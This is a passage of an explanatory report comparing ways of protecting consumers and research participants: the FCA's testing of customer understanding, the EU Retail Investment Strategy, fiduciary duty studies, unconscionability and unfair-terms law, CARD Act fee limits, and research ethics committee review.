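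Customers' understanding still matters under the Consumer Duty, but firms have to check it, which the American disclosure statutes do not require. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (March 2026) reviews how firms were doing this. The regulator surveyed 38 firms in September 2025, including banks, insurers, payment companies and providers of contracts for difference.

Several firms treated sales, or the absence of complaints, as evidence that customers understood. The FCA said this was unreliable. Customers may buy a product because they misunderstand it, and they can't complain about a charge they haven't noticed. Other firms claimed to have tested their documents but had little evidence of it, or had changed the icons and colors without making the main points clearer.

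Some firms did much better. One small firm called customers after a sale and asked them what their monthly payments were, how long the agreement lasted and what they should do if they fell behind. Another tested its renewal letter on a few customers, two of them with impaired sight, and found that the layout was hard to follow. It added a large-print version and a 100-word summary. In follow-up calls, customers understood their policies better, and fewer complained about unclear letters.

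The most demanding example was a firm that tested all its new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances, redrafting and retesting until they could recall at least 80 percent of the key points. Hardly any of the hospitals or lenders in the research on consent and disclosure have tried anything like this.

A firm can still average 80 percent when customers miss something important. If a document has five key points and everyone remembers four but nobody remembers the exit charge, the firm has met its target. Redrafting until a test succeeds also gives a firm several chances to pass by luck. Suppose 75 percent of customers would remember a point however the firm worded it. If the firm tested each draft on 20 people, it would have a 41 percent chance of reaching 80 percent with any one draft, and about a four-in-five chance of doing so at least once in three drafts. A final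 test on a larger group of new people would make a lucky pass much less likely.

### Simplifying British disclosure

The FCA has also been trying to simplify what firms give customers to read. *Consumer Duty View+* (2026), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes an FCA review of 132 documents that investors receive before they buy. A readability formula rated 6 percent of them as plain English, 63 percent as fairly difficult and 31 percent as difficult. The trials of consent forms showed that readability scores are a poor guide to comprehension, but these documents are still unlikely to be clear to most customers. In the FCA's 2024 survey, about a third of adults had poor or low financial numeracy.

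In July 2026 the FCA proposed new rules on disclosing investment costs. Before a sale, firms would combine the ongoing costs of the product and the service into one total and list one-off and transaction costs separately. After the sale, they would still report total costs in pounds and as a percentage. They would no longer have to illustrate how costs reduce an investor's returns over time. The FCA planned to publish final rules by the end of 2026.

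A single total should be easier to use than several scattered figures, but dropping the illustration could be a mistake. Payday customers borrowed less often when someone added up the fees for them. Small annual charges may need adding up too, because 1 percent a year looks minor until someone calculates the cost over 20 years. The FCA could test documents with and without the illustration to find out.

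The FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review*, a timetable it updated in June 2026, also includes a consultation on consumer credit advertising that discusses whether to review the rules on disclosing the annual percentage rate.

Another proposal would partly bring back the idea that a compliant document is enough. Britain is introducing a new kind of product summary, with rules that take full effect in June 2027. The FCA plans to treat companies that create investments and follow those rules as generally meeting the Consumer Duty's requirements on understanding. These companies would still have to consider whether to test their summaries on customers, and the value of the summaries may depend on how seriously they do so.

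### The EU Retail Investment Strategy

The European Commission tried to strengthen advisers' duties in May 2023 by proposing two laws, known together as the Retail Investment Strategy. One was a directive that would have amended five others, including MiFID II. The other was a regulation to modernize the key information document, a short summary that investors receive before buying certain products.

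The Commission's draft directive contained a new best-interest test that would have required advisers to consider an appropriate range of products, recommend the most cost-efficient of the suitable ones, and offer at least one without extra features that the client didn't need. The Commission also wanted to ban inducements, such as commissions from product providers, on sales without advice. The Parliament's economic committee and the Council, which represents the member states, removed that ban from their versions, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*.

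In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a compromise that dropped the best-interest test but kept the suitability duty, as CMS's *Political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) explains. Advisers would no longer have to assess a client's knowledge and experience when recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. They would still have to check that the product fitted the client's needs, goals and finances.

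This exemption seems reasonable. Someone who buys a cheap fund that holds thousands of shares has less to lose from not understanding it than someone who buys a contract for difference, because the fund's design limits some of the risks that she would otherwise need knowledge to avoid. The exemption's effect would have depended heavily on who decided which products were simple and cheap enough.

The deal also required products to offer value for money. Firms would have had to identify and justify all costs to investors and compare their products with similar ones. Companies that paid or received commissions would have had to show a "tangible benefit" for the client. In *Commission welcomes agreement on the Retail investment Strategy* (2025), the European Commission praised the deal but regretted that some of its rules would probably fragment the single market.

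The law firm Linklaters reported that the Council had endorsed the package by June 2026, although *Member states split over EU retail strategy* (Mitra, 2026) found governments divided over it. The Parliament's approval was supposed to be a formality, but on November 12 it rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, according to a news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*.

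Members opposed the directive for conflicting reasons. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, said it would have overloaded consumers with information about costs and products, and criticized it for not banning commissions. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, objected to adding layers of regulation while promising to simplify. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels public affairs firm, blames lobbying by fund managers, who had asked members to reject the directive. Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because most of the votes against the directive came from the left, the Greens and the Social Democrats. BETTER FINANCE, a group that represents investors, thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing rules.

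*Plenary round-up* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the directive went back to the Council and that the Parliament and Council could still negotiate changes. As of December 2026, neither the value-for-money rules nor the exemption for simple products is therefore law. An EU adviser must still assess a client's knowledge and experience, even to recommend a cheap, diversified fund.

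On the same day, the Parliament approved the regulation on key information documents. Its lead negotiator, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, says in Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026) that each document will have a "Product at a glance" section in simpler terms. The Parliament therefore passed the new disclosure rules but not the new rules on firms' conduct, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that disclosure is politically easy. But some members rejected the conduct rules because they wanted stronger ones.

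### Whether these duties improve advice

Advisers can comply with a suitability duty and still give poor advice. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors on about 280 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some actors said they had been chasing funds with high recent returns, a common mistake that tends to be profitable for advisers. Others said they already had a diversified set of cheap index funds, which leaves an adviser little to improve or earn from.

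The advisers tended to encourage the return-chasing. They also pushed funds run by professional stock-pickers, which charge higher fees, even on people who already had the index funds. They recommended the higher-fee funds in about half the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. Many of the higher-fee funds would probably have passed a suitability test, which rules out products that don't fit the client but doesn't require the adviser to choose the better of two that do.

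The visits show why regulators wanted a stricter duty. However, they took place in one city in 2008, and the actors never invested any money, so the results aren't evidence of how advisers behave under Regulation Best Interest.

Two studies of annuities, which people buy for retirement income, suggest that a stricter duty helps. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling the worse ones, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

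In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have imposed a fiduciary duty, a strict duty to act in the customer's best interest, on brokers who advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent, and insurers made cheaper annuities more widely available. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, before it had fully taken effect, so much of the change came from firms preparing for it.

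Falling sales of bad products don't prove customers did better, since some may have bought nothing or something worse. Egan, Ge and Tang estimated that investors gained overall, but that estimate depends on a model of what investors want. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi more directly measured the quality of what people bought. They compared annuity sales on either side of borders between American states that already imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers and states that didn't.

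The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities people bought by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 over ten years, earning 4.25 percent instead of 4 percent adds about $3,600, a worthwhile gain from a rule that requires no extra understanding from the customer. Both studies cover annuities, where commissions can be large and quality is hard to judge, so the benefit may be smaller for simpler products.

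### Cost, access and vague standards

Firms complain that these duties are expensive, and regulators partly agree. When the FCA proposed narrowing the Consumer Duty in June 2026, it accepted that firms had sometimes applied the duty more widely and intensively than it intended, which added unnecessary costs with no clear benefit to customers. EFAMA, which represents European fund managers, warned that the EU directive would subject firms that sell across borders to different rules in different countries.

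The cost of assessing clients can also deprive people of advice. Suppose a proper assessment takes $300 of staff time, and the firm earns 1 percent of the client's savings each year. The firm recovers that cost in about five weeks from a client with $300,000, but in five years from a client with $6,000. It may reasonably turn the second client away, and she may then buy something online with only a warning.

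A duty could improve the average product just by making business too expensive for some firms, which would hurt customers who lost their adviser. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi looked for this effect and found evidence that the duty also directly restrained poor advice. This is reassuring, but they studied people who bought annuities, so anyone who couldn't find an adviser would not appear in the sales records.

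Britain has responded to the shortage of advice with targeted support, a scheme that began in the spring of 2026. It lets firms suggest products to groups of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. A suggestion will fit some members of the group badly, but people with small savings would often get no help otherwise.

Vague standards are a harder problem. Regulation Best Interest does not define "best interest," and the SEC's staff repeatedly say that what is reasonable depends on the facts and circumstances. A cautious firm may respond by documenting everything, much as doctors protect themselves with long consent forms. The Commission's rejected test was more precise, but an adviser who only has to recommend the cheapest suitable product might neglect a slightly more expensive one that suits the client much better.

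The duties also depend on what customers say about themselves. An adviser can understand leverage on a client's behalf, but he can't know that she wants an apartment next year unless she tells him. She may describe her tolerance for risk as "medium" without having thought about losing a third of her savings. If she misunderstands the questionnaire, the firm may recommend the wrong product even if it considers her answers carefully.

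SEC staff therefore tell brokers and advisers not to rely on information that is materially inaccurate, incomplete or out of date, and to watch for conflicting goals. A client who says she wants high returns and no losses has not given her adviser enough information to make a recommendation. He could ask her which goal she would rather give up, or what she would do if her €1,000 fell to €600. She can answer both questions without knowing how a contract for difference works.

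## Contract terms that a consumer's agreement cannot make binding

Regulators can hold a firm responsible for its advice, but a customer who buys without advice still signs whatever terms the seller has drafted. The law limits the effect of that signature in two ways. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, courts can refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms. A judge applies this doctrine after a dispute has begun, by examining the particular bargain. The law also sets some protections in advance, called non-waivable terms, which stay in force even if the customer agrees to give them up.

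A worker cannot waive the minimum wage. If she agrees to less, she can still claim the full amount, even if she understood what she signed. *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms* gives other examples, including usury laws, which cap interest rates, and laws that make builders liable for defects in the buildings they sell.

### Unconscionability

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on installments from a furniture store in Washington, D.C. The store kept ownership of each item until she had paid for it, and a clause in the printed contract spread every payment across all the items she still owed money on. In April 1962 she owed $164 and bought a stereo for $514.95. If she paid $40, about $10 would have gone toward the older goods and $30 toward the stereo, so she could not finish paying for anything until she had paid for everything. If her payments had gone to the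 oldest debts first, $164 would have paid off everything but the stereo. She soon defaulted, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

The store knew that Williams was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the stereo contract listed this income and the name of her social worker. A local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help her.

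Judge Wright (1965), in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co*, held that courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. His test has two parts, which lawyers now call procedural and substantive unconscionability. For the procedural part, a court considers whether the customer had a meaningful choice, given her bargaining power, her education, and whether the seller hid important terms in fine print. For the substantive part, it considers whether the terms unreasonably favor the seller, judged by the circumstances at the time of the contract. Wright thought that someone with little real choice who signs an unreasonable contract without knowing its terms has hardly consented to all of them. He sent the case back without deciding whether Williams's contract failed the test, because the lower courts had made no findings on that question.

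Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, gives judges the same power. A judge who finds a clause unconscionable can refuse to enforce the whole contract, remove the clause, or limit its effect. If the clause had been removed, Williams would still have owed money for the stereo but could have kept the goods she had otherwise paid for. The Code doesn't define "unconscionable," but according to its official commentary, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise," not to undo bargains just because one side was stronger.

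Before finding a contract unconscionable, courts usually require some unfairness in both its terms and the process by which it was made. California's courts use a sliding scale, so they require less evidence of an unfair process when a term is very one-sided. According to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, they have generally not found a contract unconscionable unless its terms were significantly unfair, though recent cases give more weight to the process.

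### The EU's fairness test

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13) covers terms that the seller and the consumer did not negotiate individually, which includes almost all fine print. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment.

The EU's Court of Justice said in 2013 that a court should look for an imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with her position under ordinary national law. The court should judge good faith by asking whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably expect that the consumer would have agreed to the term if they had negotiated it.

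An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, such as one excluding a seller's liability for causing a customer's death or injury. Another lets a seller keep a customer's money if she cancels but doesn't require the seller to pay her equivalent compensation if it cancels. Courts can't review the price or the main subject of the contract for unfairness if the seller has stated them in plain language, so a consumer can't escape a contract merely because she paid too much for a phone.

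An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without the term. The Court of Justice reasons that the consumer has less bargaining power and knowledge than the seller, so she agrees to terms she cannot influence. Her signature is poor evidence that those terms are fair. She may not know her rights in court either, so judges who have the necessary facts must consider whether a term is unfair even if she doesn't raise it. They generally can't replace an unfair term with a milder version, because sellers would then risk little by trying the harsh one. A consumer may still choose to be bound by an unfair term, but only after the court has told her that she doesn't have to be.

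### Easy assent and later policing

American law has no general equivalent of the directive. In 2024, the American Law Institute, which also wrote the standard summary of product liability law, published a similar summary of consumer contract law, *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*. Its drafters were Oren Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, the last two of whom were already known for showing how little disclosure does for consumers. The Restatement starts from the premise that reading the terms is "neither rational nor feasible" for most consumers.

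Under the Restatement, a consumer who agrees to a purchase also accepts the fine print if the business gave reasonable notice of it and a chance to review it. The terms can arrive inside the box if the business announced them beforehand and the buyer can return the product. *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025), written by the Restatement's drafters, reports that a large and growing majority of courts already accepted this.

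The Restatement's drafters made it easy for businesses to get customers' assent to standard terms, and in exchange they wanted courts to police the content of those terms. Berman (2020), in *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law*, calls this a "grand bargain." Under the Restatement, courts presume that standard terms meet the procedural part of the unconscionability test, so the customer mainly has to show that the term is unfair in substance. A business can rebut the presumption by showing that the term affects a substantial number of customers' decisions to buy. The Restatement also stops sellers from using fine print to take back promises made by a salesperson or in an advertisement.

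Bar-Gill and colleagues compare two terms to show how the presumption works. A gym may charge less per month to members who commit for a year and agree to pay a penalty if they leave early. People generally understand this trade-off when they join, so competition gives the gym a reason to offer a reasonable deal. But an arbitration clause like Comcast's hardly ever affects anyone's decision to buy, and printing it in bold or asking for a separate signature may not change that.

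The drafters of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts first wanted to exempt from unconscionability any term that influenced enough buyers. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, recounts how consumer groups and state attorneys general objected, while businesses complained that the Restatement would encourage lawsuits. A members' meeting in 2019 approved only the section on definitions. Under the final version, consumers can challenge any term, and courts should interpret standard terms in line with consumers' reasonable expectations.

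McCoy still thinks the Restatement makes consumer contracts "easy to enter and hard to break." Courts rarely find terms unconscionable, and most consumers can't afford to sue. Many contracts also require arbitration and bar class actions, and the Supreme Court upheld such a waiver in 2011. If courts seldom strike down unfair terms, consumers have given up the protection of real assent for little in return.

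Consumers who have already paid may be unable to rely on unconscionability, because most courts, according to *Unconscionability as a Sword*, accept it as a defense against a business that sues but not as grounds for the customer to bring a claim.

### Releases from liability in medicine

Hospitals have also asked patients to sign away their rights. When Hugo Tunkl entered the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles in 1956, he signed a form releasing the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. A jury still found that the release bound him.

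In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court accepted the jury's finding that Tunkl, a patient, was capable of agreeing to release the hospital from liability, but it held the release invalid. The court reasoned that a hospital provides an essential service to the public and has far more bargaining power than a patient. The hospital had offered Tunkl only a standard form, with no option to pay more and keep his right to sue. He had also placed himself under the hospital's control, where its staff's carelessness could injure him.

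This test depends on the kind of service a business provides, while Wright's depends on how unfair a particular bargain was. The choice of test affects who wins. *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* argues that when courts consider only whether a release is unconscionable, they typically enforce it.

American regulations for federally funded research and for trials overseen by the Food and Drug Administration prohibit such advance releases. A consent form may not have participants waive or "appear to waive" their legal rights, or release researchers from liability for negligence. A participant can therefore accept the risk of an experimental drug's side effects, but she cannot sign away her claim against a researcher who carelessly gives her ten times the intended dose.

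### Fee limits and disclosure compared

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted card fees and required a new disclosure. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and Stroebel, 2015) measured the effects of both, using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American card-issuing banks.

| | Limits on fees | Repayment disclosure |
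|---|---|---|
| What the law required | Cardholders had to opt in before a bank could charge for exceeding the credit limit; late fees were usually capped at $25 | Statements had to show the cost of making only minimum payments and the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months |
| Measured effect | Fees fell by 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed per year | The share of accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent |
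| Estimated savings for consumers | $11.9 billion a year | At most $57 million a year |

The researchers compared fees on consumer cards with fees on small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. Simply comparing consumer fees before and after the Act would have been unreliable, because the financial crisis was changing how people borrowed. The same banks issued both kinds of card, and fees on the two had moved together before the Act. If consumer fees then fell more than small-business fees, the Act was probably the reason.

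People with credit scores below 660 gained the most. They had been paying fees worth 14.7 percent of their balances a year, and the Act cut those fees by about 5.3 percentage points. Fees fell by about half a percentage point for everyone else. The $11.9 billion comes from applying the average reduction to all American credit card debt, which was $744 billion in early 2010.

To estimate the most that the disclosure could have saved, the researchers assumed that everyone who responded to it would otherwise have paid nothing that month. Each would then save about $24 a year in interest, for a total of $57 million. This estimate ignores how repeated payments shrink later balances, so the true maximum could be several times higher. But even ten times that amount would be less than a twentieth of the savings from the fee limits. The disclosure might have had more effect if more people had seen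 it, but people who bank online rarely open their statements.

Even without a ban, requiring agreement can protect people if they keep the protection by doing nothing. The drop in over-limit fees accounts for most of the savings among people with low credit scores. Instead of banning these fees, the Act required banks to get the cardholder's agreement first, and the fees fell almost to zero. Banks mostly kept approving purchases over the limit but stopped charging for them. Few people apparently accepted the fee once doing so took an extra step.

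### Objections to overriding agreement

Banks that lose fee income might raise other prices. In a perfectly competitive market they would have to, because they would already be earning only enough to cover their costs. Bar-Gill and Bubb argue in *Credit Card Pricing* that competition should push up some of the prices customers notice.

Agarwal and colleagues found no such increase in interest charges. Their best estimate was that higher interest offset about zero percent of the savings, though they could not rule out an offset of up to 61 percent among people with low credit scores. Banks also did not reduce credit limits, but the figures on new accounts varied too much to show whether cards became harder to get. The data end in 2011, so the study could not detect slower changes.

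Some people may still lose from limits that help the average borrower. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, studied the CARD Act's restrictions on raising a customer's interest rate after learning more about the customer's risk. Lenders responded by charging customers more similar rates, which fell for risky borrowers but rose for some safer ones. Nelson estimates that over 30 percent of the safest borrowers among those with low credit scores then found credit too expensive. Consumers gained overall at every credit score, but largely because lenders had been making large profits, so the same rule could do more harm in a market with thin margins.

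The objection that banning a contract term takes away choice is strongest when customers understand the term. For example, a gym member might knowingly accept an early-termination fee in return for a cheaper contract, and a ban could remove that option. But if hardly anyone knows that a term exists, banning it overrides few customers' choices.

Paternalism is harder to dismiss in Williams's case. The dissenting judge wrote that she "seems to have known precisely where she stood," a remark Whitney quotes in the economics course notes *Economics 319*. Whitney adds that the decision could hurt poor customers, presumably because stores might stop selling to them on credit. But striking out the payment clause would not have stopped Williams from buying a stereo; it would only have reduced what she could lose if she fell behind. The store might have charged more to cover its extra risk, but nothing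 in the case shows how much.

Businesses can also reasonably complain that they can't predict what a court will consider unfair. Wright admitted that his test was neither simple nor mechanical. The Supreme Court has since made it harder to strike down arbitration clauses as unconscionable, so lower courts often reject them for inadequate notice instead. Bar-Gill and colleagues say that judges now devote pages to font sizes and color contrast. They expect businesses to learn to meet these requirements cheaply, and consumers to lose the protection.

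A fixed rule, such as a $25 limit on late fees, is much more predictable but also cruder, because a lawmaker has to choose one number for every customer. The EU's annex is a compromise, since it shows sellers which terms are suspect but leaves the decision to a court.

### Void terms that people still obey

An unenforceable contract term can still influence someone who believes it is binding. Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, examined 70 leases from the Boston area. Landlords often included terms that were clearly invalid under Massachusetts law and regularly left out most of the rights that tenants could not sign away. In an earlier version of the study, Furth-Matzkin used a survey of 279 tenants to argue that tenants are likely to treat the lease as enforceable in a dispute.

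*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports an experiment in which tenants gave up valid claims because of unenforceable lease terms. *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) reports experiments in which fine print discouraged people from challenging unfair treatment. A tenant may ignore her lease when she signs it, then read it when the boiler breaks and find a clause requiring her to pay for repairs. If the clause is void, she would have been better off not reading it. Marotta-Wurgler (2018) made this point in the title of a review of the lease study, *When Reading the Fine Print is Actually Worse for Consumers*.

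Landlords have little reason to remove a void clause if the only risk is that a court will ignore it. The research regulations deal with this better, because they forbid the misleading language itself. The EU directive also requires governments to provide effective ways of stopping businesses from using unfair terms, including lawsuits by consumer organizations. These measures can protect tenants who would never have gone to court.

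### Which matters are unfit for individual consent

A patient should decide whether to have back surgery, even if she understands it imperfectly, because people weigh pain against a risk of paralysis differently. It is much worse to ask her to release the surgeon from liability for negligence. Hardly any patient wants a careless surgeon, so a rule against such releases overrides few people's values. The surgeon also controls how careful he is, and a release removes one of his reasons to take care.

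Consent is also a weak safeguard when a term concerns something unlikely and distant, such as how to settle a future dispute. Few people will choose a seller based on such a term, so competition won't improve it. Consent is even weaker if the person needs the service and cannot get better terms by paying more or going elsewhere, as in *Tunkl*. Terms that take away the right to complain or sue deserve particular suspicion, because people may need that right to enforce their other rights.

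Some arrangements harm even people who understand them. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes car dealers who take a customer's old car and hand over a new one before any lender has approved the loan. If no lender accepts the original terms, the dealer can press her to take a more expensive loan. She may understand what is happening and still find it hard to refuse, because she no longer has her old car.

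Patients can consent to dangerous surgery, so high stakes alone do not make a decision unfit for consent. It can make more sense to cap a small credit card late fee than to restrict a dangerous operation, because borrowers rarely choose a card for its late fee, and a cap takes away very little that they would have wanted to choose.

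## Ethics committees that review research before anyone is asked to consent

Most studies need approval from an independent research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, before researchers may invite anyone to join. Each participant must then agree as well. These rules are stricter than those for consumer contracts, where some terms are not binding even if the consumer agrees to them, but usually nothing stops a seller from asking for that agreement.

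One reason to require committee review as well as consent is that many participants understand too little to protect themselves. But even someone who understood every word of a consent form could not detect some bad studies. She can't easily tell whether a trial is large enough to answer its question, and she can't tell whether the researchers have approached only poor people, because she sees only her own invitation. A committee can check both, and its decision protects everyone the researchers would have asked.

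### Origins

The Nuremberg Code set limits on experiments even when the subjects consented, but it created no body to enforce them. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist, described 22 studies in which researchers had endangered people, often without telling them. In one study, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they were receiving "some cells." Beecher thought a conscientious researcher was a more reliable safeguard than consent, and he did not call for committees.

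The Tuskegee study made it hard to rely on researchers' consciences. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording how syphilis progressed in hundreds of Black men in Alabama. Babb's *Regulating Human Research* quotes Charles Pollard, one of the last survivors, who said the researchers "never mentioned syphilis to me" and spoke only of "bad blood." Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972.

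Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health grants for research on people to set up review boards. The Act also created a commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Roughly, these require consent, a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, and a fair choice of participants.

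The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* dates the Declaration's requirement for independent committees to its 1975 revision. The current version of the Declaration, from October 2024, requires a committee to approve a study before it begins and requires at least one committee member to come from the general public.

### What a committee checks

The main American criteria are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A committee can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Approval normally takes a majority of the members at a meeting, and at least one member present must have mainly nonscientific concerns. If the committee rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. One experienced member can approve some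 low-risk studies alone but cannot reject them.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new sleeping pill against a placebo in 40 adults with insomnia. In earlier studies, the pill inflamed the liver in about 2 percent of people, who recovered when they stopped taking it. The committee might respond as follows.

| Requirement | Problem with the proposal | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize risks through sound design | The trial is too small and admits people with liver disease | Enroll 180 people and exclude those with liver disease |
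| Risks must be reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge gained | The researcher counts sleep advice that participants already get from their own doctors as a benefit | Leave the advice out and weigh the risks again |
| Choose participants fairly | The researcher plans to recruit only at homeless shelters, because people there are easy to find | Recruit through ordinary clinics |
| Seek and document consent | The liver risk appears on page nine, and the form does not mention other treatments | Put the main risks and alternatives first |
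| Monitor safety | The researcher would test people's livers only at the end | Test every two weeks and take people off the pill if a result is abnormal |
| Protect privacy | The data include names | Replace names with codes |

The size of the trial matters because a study that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. Suppose 30 percent of people sleep well on the placebo and 50 percent would on the pill. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, the researcher needs about

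(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

people in each group. (The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.) With only 20 in each group, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about one in four. The larger trial would probably cause about two cases of liver inflammation, compared with less than one in the smaller trial, but it is much more likely to be worth the risk.

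The committee may consider only the risks and benefits of the research itself. It should not reject a sleeping pill trial because a successful pill might encourage doctors to overprescribe, since the regulations exclude such public policy decisions from its role.

### Why approval does not replace consent

Committee approval means only that researchers may ask people to take part. A truck driver might refuse to join the insomnia trial because she can't risk being drowsy at work, while someone with a desk job might accept. The committee can't make this choice for them, because it depends on their circumstances and what they care about. Participants can also leave at any time without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to.

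A study needs both the ethics committee's approval and the participants' consent, and neither can substitute for the other. University officials may also block research that the committee has approved, but they may not approve research that it has rejected.

A committee's decision to reject a study is harder to justify when someone wants to join it. A dying patient may understand an experimental drug's dangers and still want to try it, and the law lets adults take other large risks, such as mountaineering. The committee's defenders can reply that it restricts researchers, who have their own reasons to want participants. This is a good reply when the study is badly designed, because a useless trial benefits nobody, but it is weaker when the committee objects only to a risk that the patient would accept.

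### Research without consent

A committee can waive consent for some research. Suppose a researcher wants to study 50,000 old hospital records to find out whether an antibiotic damages hearing. Many of the patients will have moved or died, so asking them all is impractical. Under the American rules, the committee may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk and the waiver won't harm the patients' rights or welfare. The study must also be impractical to do with records that don't identify the patients. Where appropriate, the researcher must give the patients relevant information afterward.

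"Minimal risk" means that any harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. The term covers most studies of records, provided the researchers keep the data secure, but not a trial of a new drug.

Hospitals sometimes ask patients for broad consent, which is permission to store their identifiable data or tissue and use them in future research. If a patient refuses, an ethics committee cannot later waive her consent for that use. The committee can still waive consent for patients who were never asked, so a hospital that wants access to as many records as possible may do better not to ask.

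The rules for waiving consent are looser when state or local officials conduct or approve research on public benefit programs. A committee can waive consent for this research if it could not practicably be done otherwise, even if the risk is more than minimal. The committee must still find the risks reasonable, but people who depend on these programs may lose a lot if their benefits change.

In emergency research, the risks can be high and the patient may be unconscious. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out when studies of FDA-regulated drugs and devices can proceed without consent. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the experimental one must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and there must be no time to get consent from a legal representative. A doctor who is not involved in the study must also agree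 that it meets the conditions.

Researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce the study publicly and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. While there is still time to treat the patient, they must try to reach a legal representative to ask for consent. If no representative is available, they must try to find a relative and ask whether the relative objects. They must tell the patient about the study as soon as possible, and the patient can then leave it. These steps give several people a chance to object, but they don't amount to consent.

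### Evidence on how well committees work

Researchers know much more about how ethics committees operate than about whether they protect anyone. Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of American committees covered 43 studies. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a paper from a Thai university, describes a review of 43 studies, apparently the same one, and says it supports researchers' complaints of inconsistency, delay and inefficiency.

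Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 studies from around the world. None was a controlled trial of ethics review. About three quarters looked at administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined these terms in a way that researchers could measure.

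Committees often disagree about the same study. In 2006 Green and colleagues reported submitting an observational study for review at 43 American veterans' clinics. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have treated the study the same way only about 56 percent of the time. Some differences are reasonable, since local patients may face different risks, but local risks are unlikely to explain why one site exempted the study and another rejected it as too dangerous.

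*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* points out that such disagreements can lead to unequal treatment of participants. They also cause delays. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that was delayed by an estimated six to eight months because it needed approval from several committees.

Delays are worse in some places than in others. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 11 percent of researchers and 4 percent of committee members reported frequent delays that significantly affected trials. About half of each group thought committees were very effective, but these opinions don't show that committees prevented any harm.

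Since 2020, most federally funded American studies that run at more than one institution have had to use a single ethics committee. This should reduce delay and contradictory demands, but one committee's mistake can now affect every site.

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for evidence that ethics committees protect people and found no validated measure of this. Researchers, sponsors and hospital staff also protect participants, so the committee's contribution is hard to isolate. A committee may also prevent harm by deterring researchers from proposing dangerous studies, but this effect would not appear in its records.

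Government inspections are not a good substitute. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded health research, inspected an average of seven institutions a year from 2010 to 2021. More than 1,600 organizations ran committees under its supervision, so at that rate inspecting each one once would take over two centuries. The FDA inspected many more, but the problems it cited most often in its warnings were poor minutes and missing written procedures, and a committee can keep good records and still make bad decisions.

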